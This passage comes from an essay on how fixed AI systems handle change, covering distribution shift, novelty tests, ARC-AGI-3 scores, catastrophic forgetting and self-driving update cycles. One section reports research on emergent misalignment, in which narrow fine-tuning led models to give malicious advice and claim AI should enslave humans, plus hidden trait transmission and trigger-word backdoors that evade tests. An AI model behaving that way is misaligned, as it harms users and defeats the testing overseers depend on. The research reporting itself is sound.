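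Drexler's reply addresses the safety of broad components better than their robustness. The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem has information about what has changed, which a fixed component has to get from somewhere. The rule checker might have a perfect model of compensation law and still pay £240 for a new whiplash claim because nobody has given it the new tariff. To benefit from broad knowledge, the system needs interfaces that carry information about changes as well as the details of each claim.

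Reusing a fixed component in a new system can also expose mistakes that had no effect in the original one. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a driving system with a component that recognises objects and a rule that the car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both lead to the same decision, training may leave the component labelling pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so no test of its driving will reveal the mistake. If engineers then move the unchanged component into an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will fail to stop for pedestrians because the component labels them as red lights.

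Drexler counted the reuse of tested components as one of the main advantages of his scheme. The ambulance case shows that engineers need to test what a component's outputs mean as well as whether the finished product behaves correctly. They could have caught the fault by showing the component a pedestrian and reading its label. That check is easy if the interface uses words such as "pedestrian", but hard if the components exchange long lists of numbers learned in training.

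### Fixed models in new hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with changes in conditions that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years. One dataset tested whether a network could detect tumours in small patches of microscope images. The network classified 93.2% of new patches correctly when they came from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% when they came from a hospital it had never seen. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied a good deal between training runs.

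The error rose from 6.8% to 29.7%, so by Ben-David's bound, half the divergence plus $\lambda$ must have been at least 0.229. The rise alone does not show which of the two terms was responsible. But the nature of tumours does not change between hospitals, so differences in staining and equipment are a more likely cause than a change in the right answers.

The same year, a fixed model already in use did badly in an independent test. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplied its customers with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of this model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The main measure was the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, which is 0.5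 for guessing. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the value in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

The Michigan result clearly shows the risk of relying on a developer's own tests, but it is a less clear measure of distribution shift. Evaluators can define sepsis and date its onset differently, and these choices affect the score even when the patients are the same.

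Both were specialised models trained on one kind of data. Broader training has since helped in related tests. Uselis and colleagues, for instance, found that small classifiers built on the fixed features of large pretrained models handled unseen combinations better than networks trained from scratch. In both cases, the designers had also fully anticipated the hospital's task, and only the conditions were new.

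### Novelties hidden from the builders

It is hard to test a system on something its builders did not foresee when the builders also write the test. The US defence research agency DARPA tried to solve this problem with a programme called SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how it separated ten teams that built agents from six teams that evaluated them. The evaluators designed the changes and kept them secret. Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California, argues for the same separation in USC Viterbi's *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*

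The agents played games such as Monopoly and Angry Birds, and some also recognised images or human activities. At an unannounced point in a series of games, the evaluators changed something. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types of change with chess. The board might gain extra columns, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return after a delay. Each agent was compared with a baseline that could not adapt, using the ratio

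$$\text{reaction score}=\frac{\text{agent's performance after the change}}{\text{baseline's performance before it}}$$

An agent can have a high ratio without having adapted well. If the baseline used to win 60% of its games and the agent now wins 75%, the ratio is 1.25. But the agent may have won 90% before the change, in which case it coped rather badly.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Monopoly. It played trials of 100 games against three programmed opponents, with one change introduced at some point in each trial. To choose a move, the agent looked one step ahead and added up four quantities: the value of its property, its expected rent over the next few turns, its expected rent in the longer run, and the benefit of completing a colour set. This sum used adjustable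 values for facts such as rents and dice probabilities. When the agent noticed that a rent had changed or that a die was landing on six too often, it updated the relevant value but kept the same formula.

The table shows its results before any change and after some of the changes. *Attribute* changes altered amounts such as rents and mortgage rates. *Representation* changes moved properties around the board or between colour sets. *Class* changes introduced new kinds of property or action.

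| Change | Trials in which the agent detected it correctly | Games won | Games won by the best other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |

The agent did well when the change altered a number or an arrangement that its formula already included. In two of these cases it won more often than before, perhaps because the change hurt its programmed opponents more. After the hard changes of class it won only 28.9% of games, compared with the 25% that each of four equally good players would win. The evaluators did not disclose what those changes were, but a plausible explanation is that a new kind of property or action needed a term that the formula lacked. In that case, updating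 the existing terms would not help, just as better routing does not help an insurer that has no component for sketches.

The agent correctly detected the hard changes of representation in only 32% of trials, yet it still won 81.6% of the games. Holder and colleagues likewise found across the programme that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, and that being able to describe the change did not significantly help agents adapt to it. Some agents that could not adapt at all still did well because their method did not depend on what had changed.

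Engineers can sometimes build in that kind of resilience. If the insurer's rule checker stores the whiplash tariff as a list of numbers, it becomes wrong when the tariff changes, but if it looks up the official table for every claim, it keeps using the right amounts, even though the component is just as fixed. The engineers only need to foresee that the amounts might change, not when or by how much.

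SAIL-ON came closer than most tests to posing unforeseen tasks, but the teams building systems for it knew that a change would come and which game it would affect. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of roughly 45 to 50 changes for Monopoly. The evaluators periodically released small sets of these so that teams could improve their systems before the next round. The evaluators also had to think of every change themselves, and Holder and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-world task is one that nobody has yet considered, even in a simulation.

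Most of the agents in SAIL-ON were built to update themselves, so their results are not evidence of what a fixed model can do by reading and reasoning about its recent experience. In 2021 few people would have expected that approach to work well, but more recent tests of language models suggest that it can.

### Learning the rules of a game in context

Rodionov tested his agent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games released in March 2026 as a successor to Chollet's puzzles. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Human testers can solve all the games.

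ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders could not read, and compressed long conversations. The table shows the scores at four reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
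|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At each setting, the foundation tested the same model with and without preserving its reasoning, and preserving it added 36 to 60 percentage points. So the gain came from the information available to the model during play. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. We would expect this from Richens and colleagues' theorem for an agent that plans many steps ahead, except that Astra acquired part of its model of the world while playing. A system can get the knowledge the theorem requires from its context as well as from its training.

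The headline of Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness all the credit, which is too simple. An earlier experiment helps to separate the two influences. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without preserved reasoning and compression. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, and with the two settings GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. If its score with the official harness was $a$, the results form a familiar kind of table:

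| | Official harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $a$ | about $3a$ |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A score cannot exceed 100%, so $a$ was at most about 33%. Replacing the model added at least 29 points (first column) and preserving the reasoning added 36 (bottom row), so neither change alone accounts for the result. The calculation assumes that the two organisations used comparable harnesses and games, which may not be exactly right.

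Even the comparison across a row understates how much Astra learned in context, because with the Standard harness it still had to discover the rules as it played and could keep notes on them. Astra would probably have scored much lower with a harness that deleted everything after each move, but the published figures do not include that test.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin writes that the foundation revised five of its metrics after publication, so some caution is warranted about figures other than the main scores. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version of Astra was the first to score 100%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), that version also used the Provider Adapter harness.

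Faisal's report also covers the foundation's annual competition, whose winning programs can run offline. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of non-interactive puzzles, the best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. These results are weaker evidence about fixed systems, because Faisal attributes the progress partly to adaptation during the test, which in earlier ARC competitions often meant adjusting a model's parameters on each puzzle.

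The games in the ARC-AGI-3 test were new to Astra, but its developers knew roughly what to expect. Anyone can play the public games, and OpenAI published a study of which settings raised its scores about five weeks before the Astra results came out. By Chollet's distinction, Astra generalised strongly as a system, but its developers had prepared for this type of task. Even so, a fixed model that learns the rules of hidden games is far beyond what he thought any system could do in 2019.

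The games also let a player press a button to see what happens and start again after losing, which many tasks do not allow. Holder and colleagues draw a similar contrast between interactive tasks, where an agent receives feedback as it acts, and perceptual ones, where it has to ask someone for the right answer. The sepsis model could not have experimented on patients, and it would have learned only later whether an alert was right. The insurer's agent can try some actions, such as searching the records again or phoning a customer back, but it should not make a payment as a test.

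Richens and colleagues argue that in domains too complicated to model in advance, a system will need to learn some things during use, and that the speed of interaction limits this learning. A model can learn in context within a single task, but like Drexler's scientist without long-term memory, it has to start again on the next task unless the system stores what it worked out.

### Freelance work across a year of new models

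The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on something closer to ordinary work: real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

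That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, but it doesn't measure how well a fixed system copes with change, because no system in the comparison improved while in use. A company that bought the best agent of October 2025 and never updated it would presumably still have an agent that succeeds on about 2.5% of such projects. The increase came from replacing models, along with any improvements in the tools and harnesses around them. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributed, like the one possible for ARC-AGI-3.

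The 41.3% is more relevant as a snapshot, showing that one fixed model can match a professional on about two in five projects it has not done before. The model must learn what the client wants from the brief and the attached files, so the result includes some in-context learning. The individual projects are new to the model, but they are ordinary kinds of paid work, and developers have known about the index for over a year, so the projects are better described as new examples of foreseen tasks than as unforeseen tasks.

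In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI, a research organisation, itself needed done. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Developers could hardly have prepared for one organisation's internal work, so this test is nearer to the situation of an insurer with an odd claim. However, the models started from a written request, while an employee has had months to learn how the organisation likes things done.

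## Can learning be confined to known tasks?

Employees don't usually get worse at arithmetic while learning how their organisation likes its reports written, but a neural network might, because it uses many of the same parameters for both. *Confined learning* is learning meant to change behaviour only on a chosen set of known tasks. For the insurer, it would mean that the system learns from settled repair claims and handles every other claim at least as well as before.

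### What one update does to other claims

Suppose a linear model predicts the payment for a claim from two features, one for repairs to the car and one for damaged belongings. Its output for a claim $x$ is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds the two parameters. If the output is too low by an error $e$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta e x$ to the parameters. The output for any other claim $x'$ then changes by

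$$\Delta f(x')=\eta\,e\,(x\cdot x')$$

Training the model only on a repairs-only claim, $x=(1,0)$, also changes its output for a mixed claim, $x'=(0.6,0.8)$. With a step size of 0.5 and an error of 1, the output for the mixed claim rises by $0.5\times1\times0.6=0.3$. If one unit is £100, the model's payout on the mixed claim rises by £30.

The £30 is useful transfer if garages have raised their prices, because the mixed claim should then go up too, but it is interference if the mixed claim was already right. Both come from the same inner product of 0.6. If that product were zero, there would be no interference between the two claims, but the mixed claim would also gain nothing from what the model learned about repairs.

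*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference by comparing the gradients of the error on two examples. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one example helps with the other, which is transfer. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts, which is interference. Engineers who have the right answers for both examples can therefore tell the two apart and block only the harmful updates. They can't do this for a task nobody has foreseen, because they have no examples of it.

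Blocking an update on one task can also move the damage to another. In *gradient projection*, engineers remove the part of each update that would change the outputs on protected examples. To protect the mixed claim, they replace $x$ in the update with

$$x-(x\cdot x')\,x'=(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48)$$

The table compares the two updates.

| Claim | Ordinary update | Update that protects the mixed claim |
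|---|---|---|
| Repairs only $(1,0)$ | +£50 | +£32 |
| Mixed $(0.6,0.8)$ | +£30 | £0 |
| Belongings only $(0,1)$ | £0 | −£24 |

The ordinary update would not have changed the belongings-only claim, but the protected update cuts it by £24. The engineers could protect that claim too, but this model has only two parameters, so it could then learn nothing. Engineers could protect many more examples in a large network, but only those that somebody has thought to include.

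### How far this carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, the same formula holds approximately for a small step if gradients of the output replace the inputs:

$$\Delta f(x')\approx\eta\,e\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

Consider a network with a single intermediate feature, $f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, whose three parameters all start at 1. The gradient with respect to $(v,b_1,b_2)$ is $(1,1,0)$ for the repairs-only claim and $(1,0,1)$ for the belongings-only claim. The claims have nothing in common, but their gradients have an inner product of 1 because both outputs depend on $v$. After one step on the repairs-only claim, with a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1, the output for the belongings-only claim rises from 1 to 1.1. The inner product also rises to 1.1, so the next step will have a slightly different effect.

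Researchers call the table of these inner products the *neural tangent kernel*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) used it to derive how much a network forgets, assuming that the kernel stays constant during training. For language models, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for a single step, but the formula leaves out an error term proportional to the square of the step size. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses a kernel that changes with the model. The inner-product account thus explains well why an update spreads, but it can't reliably predict where thousands of updates will spread in a model with billions of parameters.

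Retraining a model towards its old behaviour may not fully undo an update. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that such retraining can restore a model's measured score while leaving differences that affect how it responds to later training. An insurer that wants its old model back can avoid this by reloading the saved file.

### Penalties and replay

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. Psychologists described it in neural networks in 1989. One well-known remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, dates from 2017 and penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. In its simplest form, training minimises

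$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of parameter $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions on the old task depend on that parameter. Suppose the new task's error is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the old value is 0. Training then ends at $\theta=1/(1+\lambda F)$. If $\lambda F=9$, the parameter moves only a tenth of the way to where the new task needs it. If $\lambda F=0.1$, it moves 91% of the way.

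The method gives up some learning on the new task to protect the old ones. It also calculates each parameter's importance from known tasks only. A parameter that matters only for unforeseen tasks has an $F$ near zero, so training can change it freely.

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training. In *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, Mendez and Eaton (2020) compared replay with elastic weight consolidation on a network that learned ten tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two handwritten digits apart. Average accuracy at the end was 64.4% without protection, 66.0% with elastic weight consolidation and 91.2% with replay. But on 50 tasks of recognising symbols from different alphabets, replay reduced the undivided network's accuracy from 68.9% to 43.2%.

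Replay requires old data, which the makers of a language model may not release. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this problem by having the model generate text before the new training and then replaying that text. They added a penalty on the *KL divergence* between the old and new models' predictions, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. When they taught the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked about as well with self-generated text as with text from another model's training data.

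However, a model with six million parameters, trained on 17,000 words or word pieces per parameter, had to lose some of its English to improve its Spanish. A model trained on only 20 per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them for a very long time. The small specialists that Drexler recommends may therefore be among the hardest models to update without forgetting.

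Self-generated replay may also miss rare tasks. If a model produces text relevant to a task once in 100,000 samples, a set of 10,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including any. Replayed text about similar subjects may still partly protect the task, but this is much less certain than for a task that the samples cover.

### Separate parameters and two-stage learning

Engineers can avoid changing old parameters by giving each new task its own. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that add modules for new tasks and others that use masks to reserve parts of a network for particular tasks. If the system correctly identifies the task, its behaviour on old tasks doesn't change. But the model grows or uses up its spare parameters, and new learning can't improve the frozen parts that earlier tasks use. Libraries of adapters apply the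 same idea to language models, and they need a good router to select the right adapter.

A *masked update* changes only selected parameters of a shared network. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Kumar, 2025) taught models Galician, Swahili and Urdu by attaching adapters to some of the first and last layers and freezing everything else. This gave the best overall balance between the new and old languages. But the number of parameters changed is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In the two-layer network above, changing $v$ alone alters the payment for every claim. In a test where a small model learned mathematics, Marek and colleagues found that low-rank adapters learned less and forgot more than full training.

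Mendez and Eaton proposed a compromise for systems made of components. When a new task arrives, the system first keeps its components fixed and learns only how to combine them. It does this because its errors are large early in training, and correcting them by changing shared components could ruin those components for other tasks. Once it can do the task reasonably well, it freezes the combination and adapts the components, using replay or a penalty to protect earlier tasks. It may also add a component, which it keeps only if accuracy on separate test data improves.

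In one experiment, the system learned 20 image-recognition tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of object. The table shows average accuracy after the last task. In the first column, the system learned one way of combining components for each task. In the second, a small network chose the combination for each image.

| Treatment of components | One combination per task | Combination chosen per image |
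|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| Fixed, but the system can add new ones | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| Adapted with replay | 58.7% | 75.9% |
| Adapted with replay, and the system can add new ones | 77.6% | 74.9% |

The original components were enough when the system could combine them flexibly, even though it had formed them on only four tasks. When the way of combining them was rigid, the system needed to add more components. This is some of the best evidence for Drexler's view that a system can keep its components fixed and do its learning elsewhere. However, the system trained on labelled examples of each task before being tested on it, so this is evidence of how well fixed components support learning a new task, and much weaker evidence of how well they support a first attempt at one.

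### Staying close to the original model

The choice of training answers also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods were similarly successful on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

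They explained the difference with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer with any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives the answer "4" a probability of 50%, the other four even digits 10% each and the odd digits 10% in total. The smallest change that makes it always right is to remove the odd digits and scale up the rest in proportion. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old is then

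$$\ln\frac{1}{0.9}\approx0.11$$

If the supplied label is always "0", the network also ends up always right, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$, more than twenty times as large. Reinforcement learning tends to make the smaller change, because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the successful ones.

In this small network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the parameters accounted for only 58%, even when the researchers weighted them by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. For the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. The small network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to its existing answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit came from staying close to the model's existing behaviour,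 and engineers can measure that closeness without data from old tasks.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, which an insurer may not have for its letters. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert examples instead of scores. The method gives one copy of the model a question with an expert's answer, and gives a second copy only the question. The second copy writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards those of the first copy. This trains the model to answer as it would if it had been given the example.

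With self-distillation, a seven-billion-parameter model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing earlier skills. Supervised fine-tuning made the model lose each skill once training on the next one began. It could also harm the skill being taught. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on medical answers without the reasoning reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

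Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and some earlier abilities still declined slightly. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had only three billion parameters, because that model was too weak at learning from examples in its context. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of related methods in models that reason before answering, so the good results may not extend to every kind of self-distillation.

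### Learning outside the parameters

The insurer could leave every parameter unchanged and store corrections in an external memory. If the system retrieves nothing for a claim, the model receives the same input as before and treats the claim the same way, which none of the methods that train shared parameters can guarantee.

The retrieval rule determines how far the learning spreads. The repairs-only and mixed claims have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a system that requires 0.8 will not retrieve a repair correction for the mixed claim, which prevents both transfer and interference. If the threshold is 0.6 or lower, the model receives the correction and has to determine whether it applies. If the adjuster wrote "repairs only, from 1 June", a good language model can use the correction for the repair part of a mixed claim and ignore it for damaged belongings. A written record can therefore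 allow transfer while preventing interference in a way that a gradient step can't, provided the model applies the record only within its stated limits.

The self-distillation paper compared memory with training on new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in training, and asked questions about them. *Indirect* questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts without mentioning them.

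| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model that receives the right article | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |

The fixed model did best, but the researchers always gave it the right article. A real search would sometimes miss it, particularly for an indirect question that shares few words with the article. The result suggests that for new facts, a fixed model's main difficulty is finding the right record. New skills, such as reading a junction sketch, may be harder to write down than facts.

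Hou and colleagues describe a general shift from updating a model's parameters to updating memories, skill libraries and other parts of the system around it. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, try to combine the two approaches. The model learns from its context while in use, then goes through a "sleep" phase that transfers what it learned into newly activated parameters. The older, more stable parameters keep their earlier knowledge. This would address the amnesia of Drexler's scientist, but the insurer would have to test a new model after each sleep phase.

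### A known task in familiar conditions

For known tasks that stay the same, the evidence supports confined learning fairly well. Old behaviour stays exactly the same when new learning uses separate parameters or when retrieval returns nothing, and replay or self-distillation can keep changes small. The insurer can also check an update on 3,000 randomly chosen old claims. If none comes out worse, it can be 95% confident that the update harms fewer than about one in 1,000 such claims.

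The claims used to check the system have to resemble the claims it will process. A check on 3,000 typed forms gives no assurance about handwritten ones, even if the rule checker is supposed to treat both alike.

### A known task in changed conditions

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training can improve a model's performance on a task in familiar conditions and worsen it in others. They took image models that had already learned good general features and either trained only the final layer or fine-tuned the whole network. They then tested both versions on ten datasets with a distribution shift, such as sketches in place of photographs.

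| What training changed | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Whole network | 85% | 59% |

On these averages, training the whole network is better only if fewer than two in nine images come from the shifted conditions. An engineer who tested only familiar images would choose to train the whole network.

The two-layer network from earlier shows what goes wrong. Suppose the correct payment is now 2 for a repairs-only claim and 2 for a belongings-only claim, and the network outputs 1 for each. Its features have the right proportions but the wrong scale. Training uses repairs-only claims. If only the final parameter $v$ can change, it rises to 2 and both payments become correct. If all the parameters can change in small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both rise to $\sqrt2$. The repairs-only payment is then $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, but the belongings-only payment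 is $\sqrt2\times1\approx1.41$. Training doesn't change $b_2$, because no training claim includes belongings, so the two features no longer have the right proportions.

Stopping the training early did not solve the problem. Training the final layer first and then the whole network worked better. By the second stage the errors are small, so the features change much less. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on shifted ones. It resembles Mendez and Eaton's advice to combine existing components before adapting them, and works for a similar reason.

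Whole-network training could still do better under a shift when the original features were poor or the shift was small. The experiments used image models from several years ago, and newer methods that keep a language model close to its original behaviour may do less damage. But the insurer can't assume that an update is harmless in conditions it hasn't tested, so it should keep some accents, handwriting styles and bad phone lines out of the training data and use them only for testing.

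### A new task

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or statements that AI should enslave humans, to ordinary questions unrelated to coding 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A fine-tuned version of the more capable GPT-4.1 gave such answers about 50% of the time. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

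Betley and colleagues selected the questions, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday use. But the controls make general damage from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for a security lesson. They suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples imply. The closeness principle from *RL's Razor* may also contribute, since insecure code is a less surprising answer when somebody has requested it, so the model has to change less to produce it.

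Stopping training early did not easily solve the problem here either. In a 32-billion-parameter model, coding performance and misalignment followed different trajectories, but both kept increasing with further training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other training schedules and found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. The inner-product account would predict this overlap, because training on one kind of prompt changes parameters that the other also uses.

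Inspecting training data may not reveal that it will make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Tests can also miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request.

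An insurer is unlikely to train its letter-writing model on malicious examples, but it might train it on thousands of letters that refused payment a little too readily. Nobody has shown that this would make the model less honest with a customer who asks about something else, but the experiments show that passing every test on refusal letters would not rule it out.

Repeated updates can also reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which involved telling apart two new kinds of object. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they learned about as well as a simple linear model or worse. In another test, a simulated four-legged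 robot had to relearn to walk whenever the floor's friction changed, and with a standard learning method it did worse after each change.

Many units in these networks had become inactive. The researchers kept the networks able to learn by continually resetting a small proportion of the least-used units to random values. Sutton, one of the researchers, wants agents to keep adapting to a world too large for them to represent, and this result supports that aim. But resetting could hurt performance on unforeseen tasks, because a rare task might need a unit that current tasks seldom use. The experiments used fairly small networks, and in 2024 a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. A language model that receives a few updates a year may never lose its ability to learn in this way, but one that learns continuously might.

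The insurer therefore has no test that can show an update is harmless for a new task. It could keep the original model for unfamiliar requests and use the updated copy only for claims that it recognises as known types. Suppose the updated copy misbehaves on 20% of unfamiliar requests, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did on the selected questions, and the coordinator sends it 5% of unfamiliar requests by mistake. The update then causes bad answers to 1% of unfamiliar requests, instead of the 20% it would cause if the updated copy handled everything. But the original model would lack what the insurer has learned since release, even when that would help with a new task, such as a new type of claim that depends on the current price of garage labour.

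## Are updates between releases fast enough for unforeseen cases?

The next release can update the original model, which the insurer keeps for unfamiliar requests, to handle new kinds of claim. The wait matters more when new kinds of claim appear often or corrections take a long time. Self-driving cars have the best public record of how often unforeseen cases arise and how long corrections take, because US companies must report safety defects to the regulator, with dates.

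### The release cycle

Developers who pool experience from many copies first search the copies' records for failures. They add the failures to the training data or edit the code, train a new version centrally and test it on old and new cases. Then they install it, usually on a few copies first. The delay before a correction reaches every copy is therefore

$$d=d_{\text{notice}}+d_{\text{correct}}+d_{\text{test}}+d_{\text{install}}$$

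A system that learns on the spot skips the last two terms, so nobody has tested the changed version before it acts.

For rare events, learning on the spot can correct a fleet more slowly than a central update. If each of 3,000 cars meets some situation once in ten years and an update takes eight weeks, the fleet makes about 46 more errors before the correction arrives. If each car learned only from its own mistakes, all 3,000 would eventually make the error.

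Learning on the spot is better when the same car soon meets the same situation again. For example, a road on its usual route might close for a week and reopen long before the next release. Neither method helps with the first encounter.

The rarer an error is, the longer it takes to test for. To be 95% confident that a new version makes an error less than once per million miles, developers need about three million miles without that error. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day would take 150 days. The whole fleet of 3,000 would take five days, but then the public would be taking part in the test. Simulators are faster, but they contain only situations that somebody thought of or that a car has already recorded.

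### How Waymo and Tesla build their systems

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a partly divided design. Waymo said in late 2025 that one part of its model combines camera, radar and laser data, while another predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate check then validates the path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers as well as readable items such as objects and lanes, and Waymo can train them together.

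Tesla went further towards a single network. According to its release notes, version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 hand-written triggers that made customers' cars send in clips of useful moments, for instance when two measurements of the same thing disagreed. New networks first ran in "shadow mode", in which they made predictions without steering the car.

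Like any other list written in advance, these triggers may miss an unforeseen situation that a car drives through.

The two designs probably make different corrections easy. Waymo's engineers can sometimes identify the feature that misfired and change its priority. With a single network, engineers would more often have to change the training examples and then check that the rest of the driving had not changed. But the public evidence on Tesla's driverless cars is too limited for a comparison. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports a petition about some 1,000 vehicles, but the regulator was still reviewing the allegation.

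### A fault that arrived with an update

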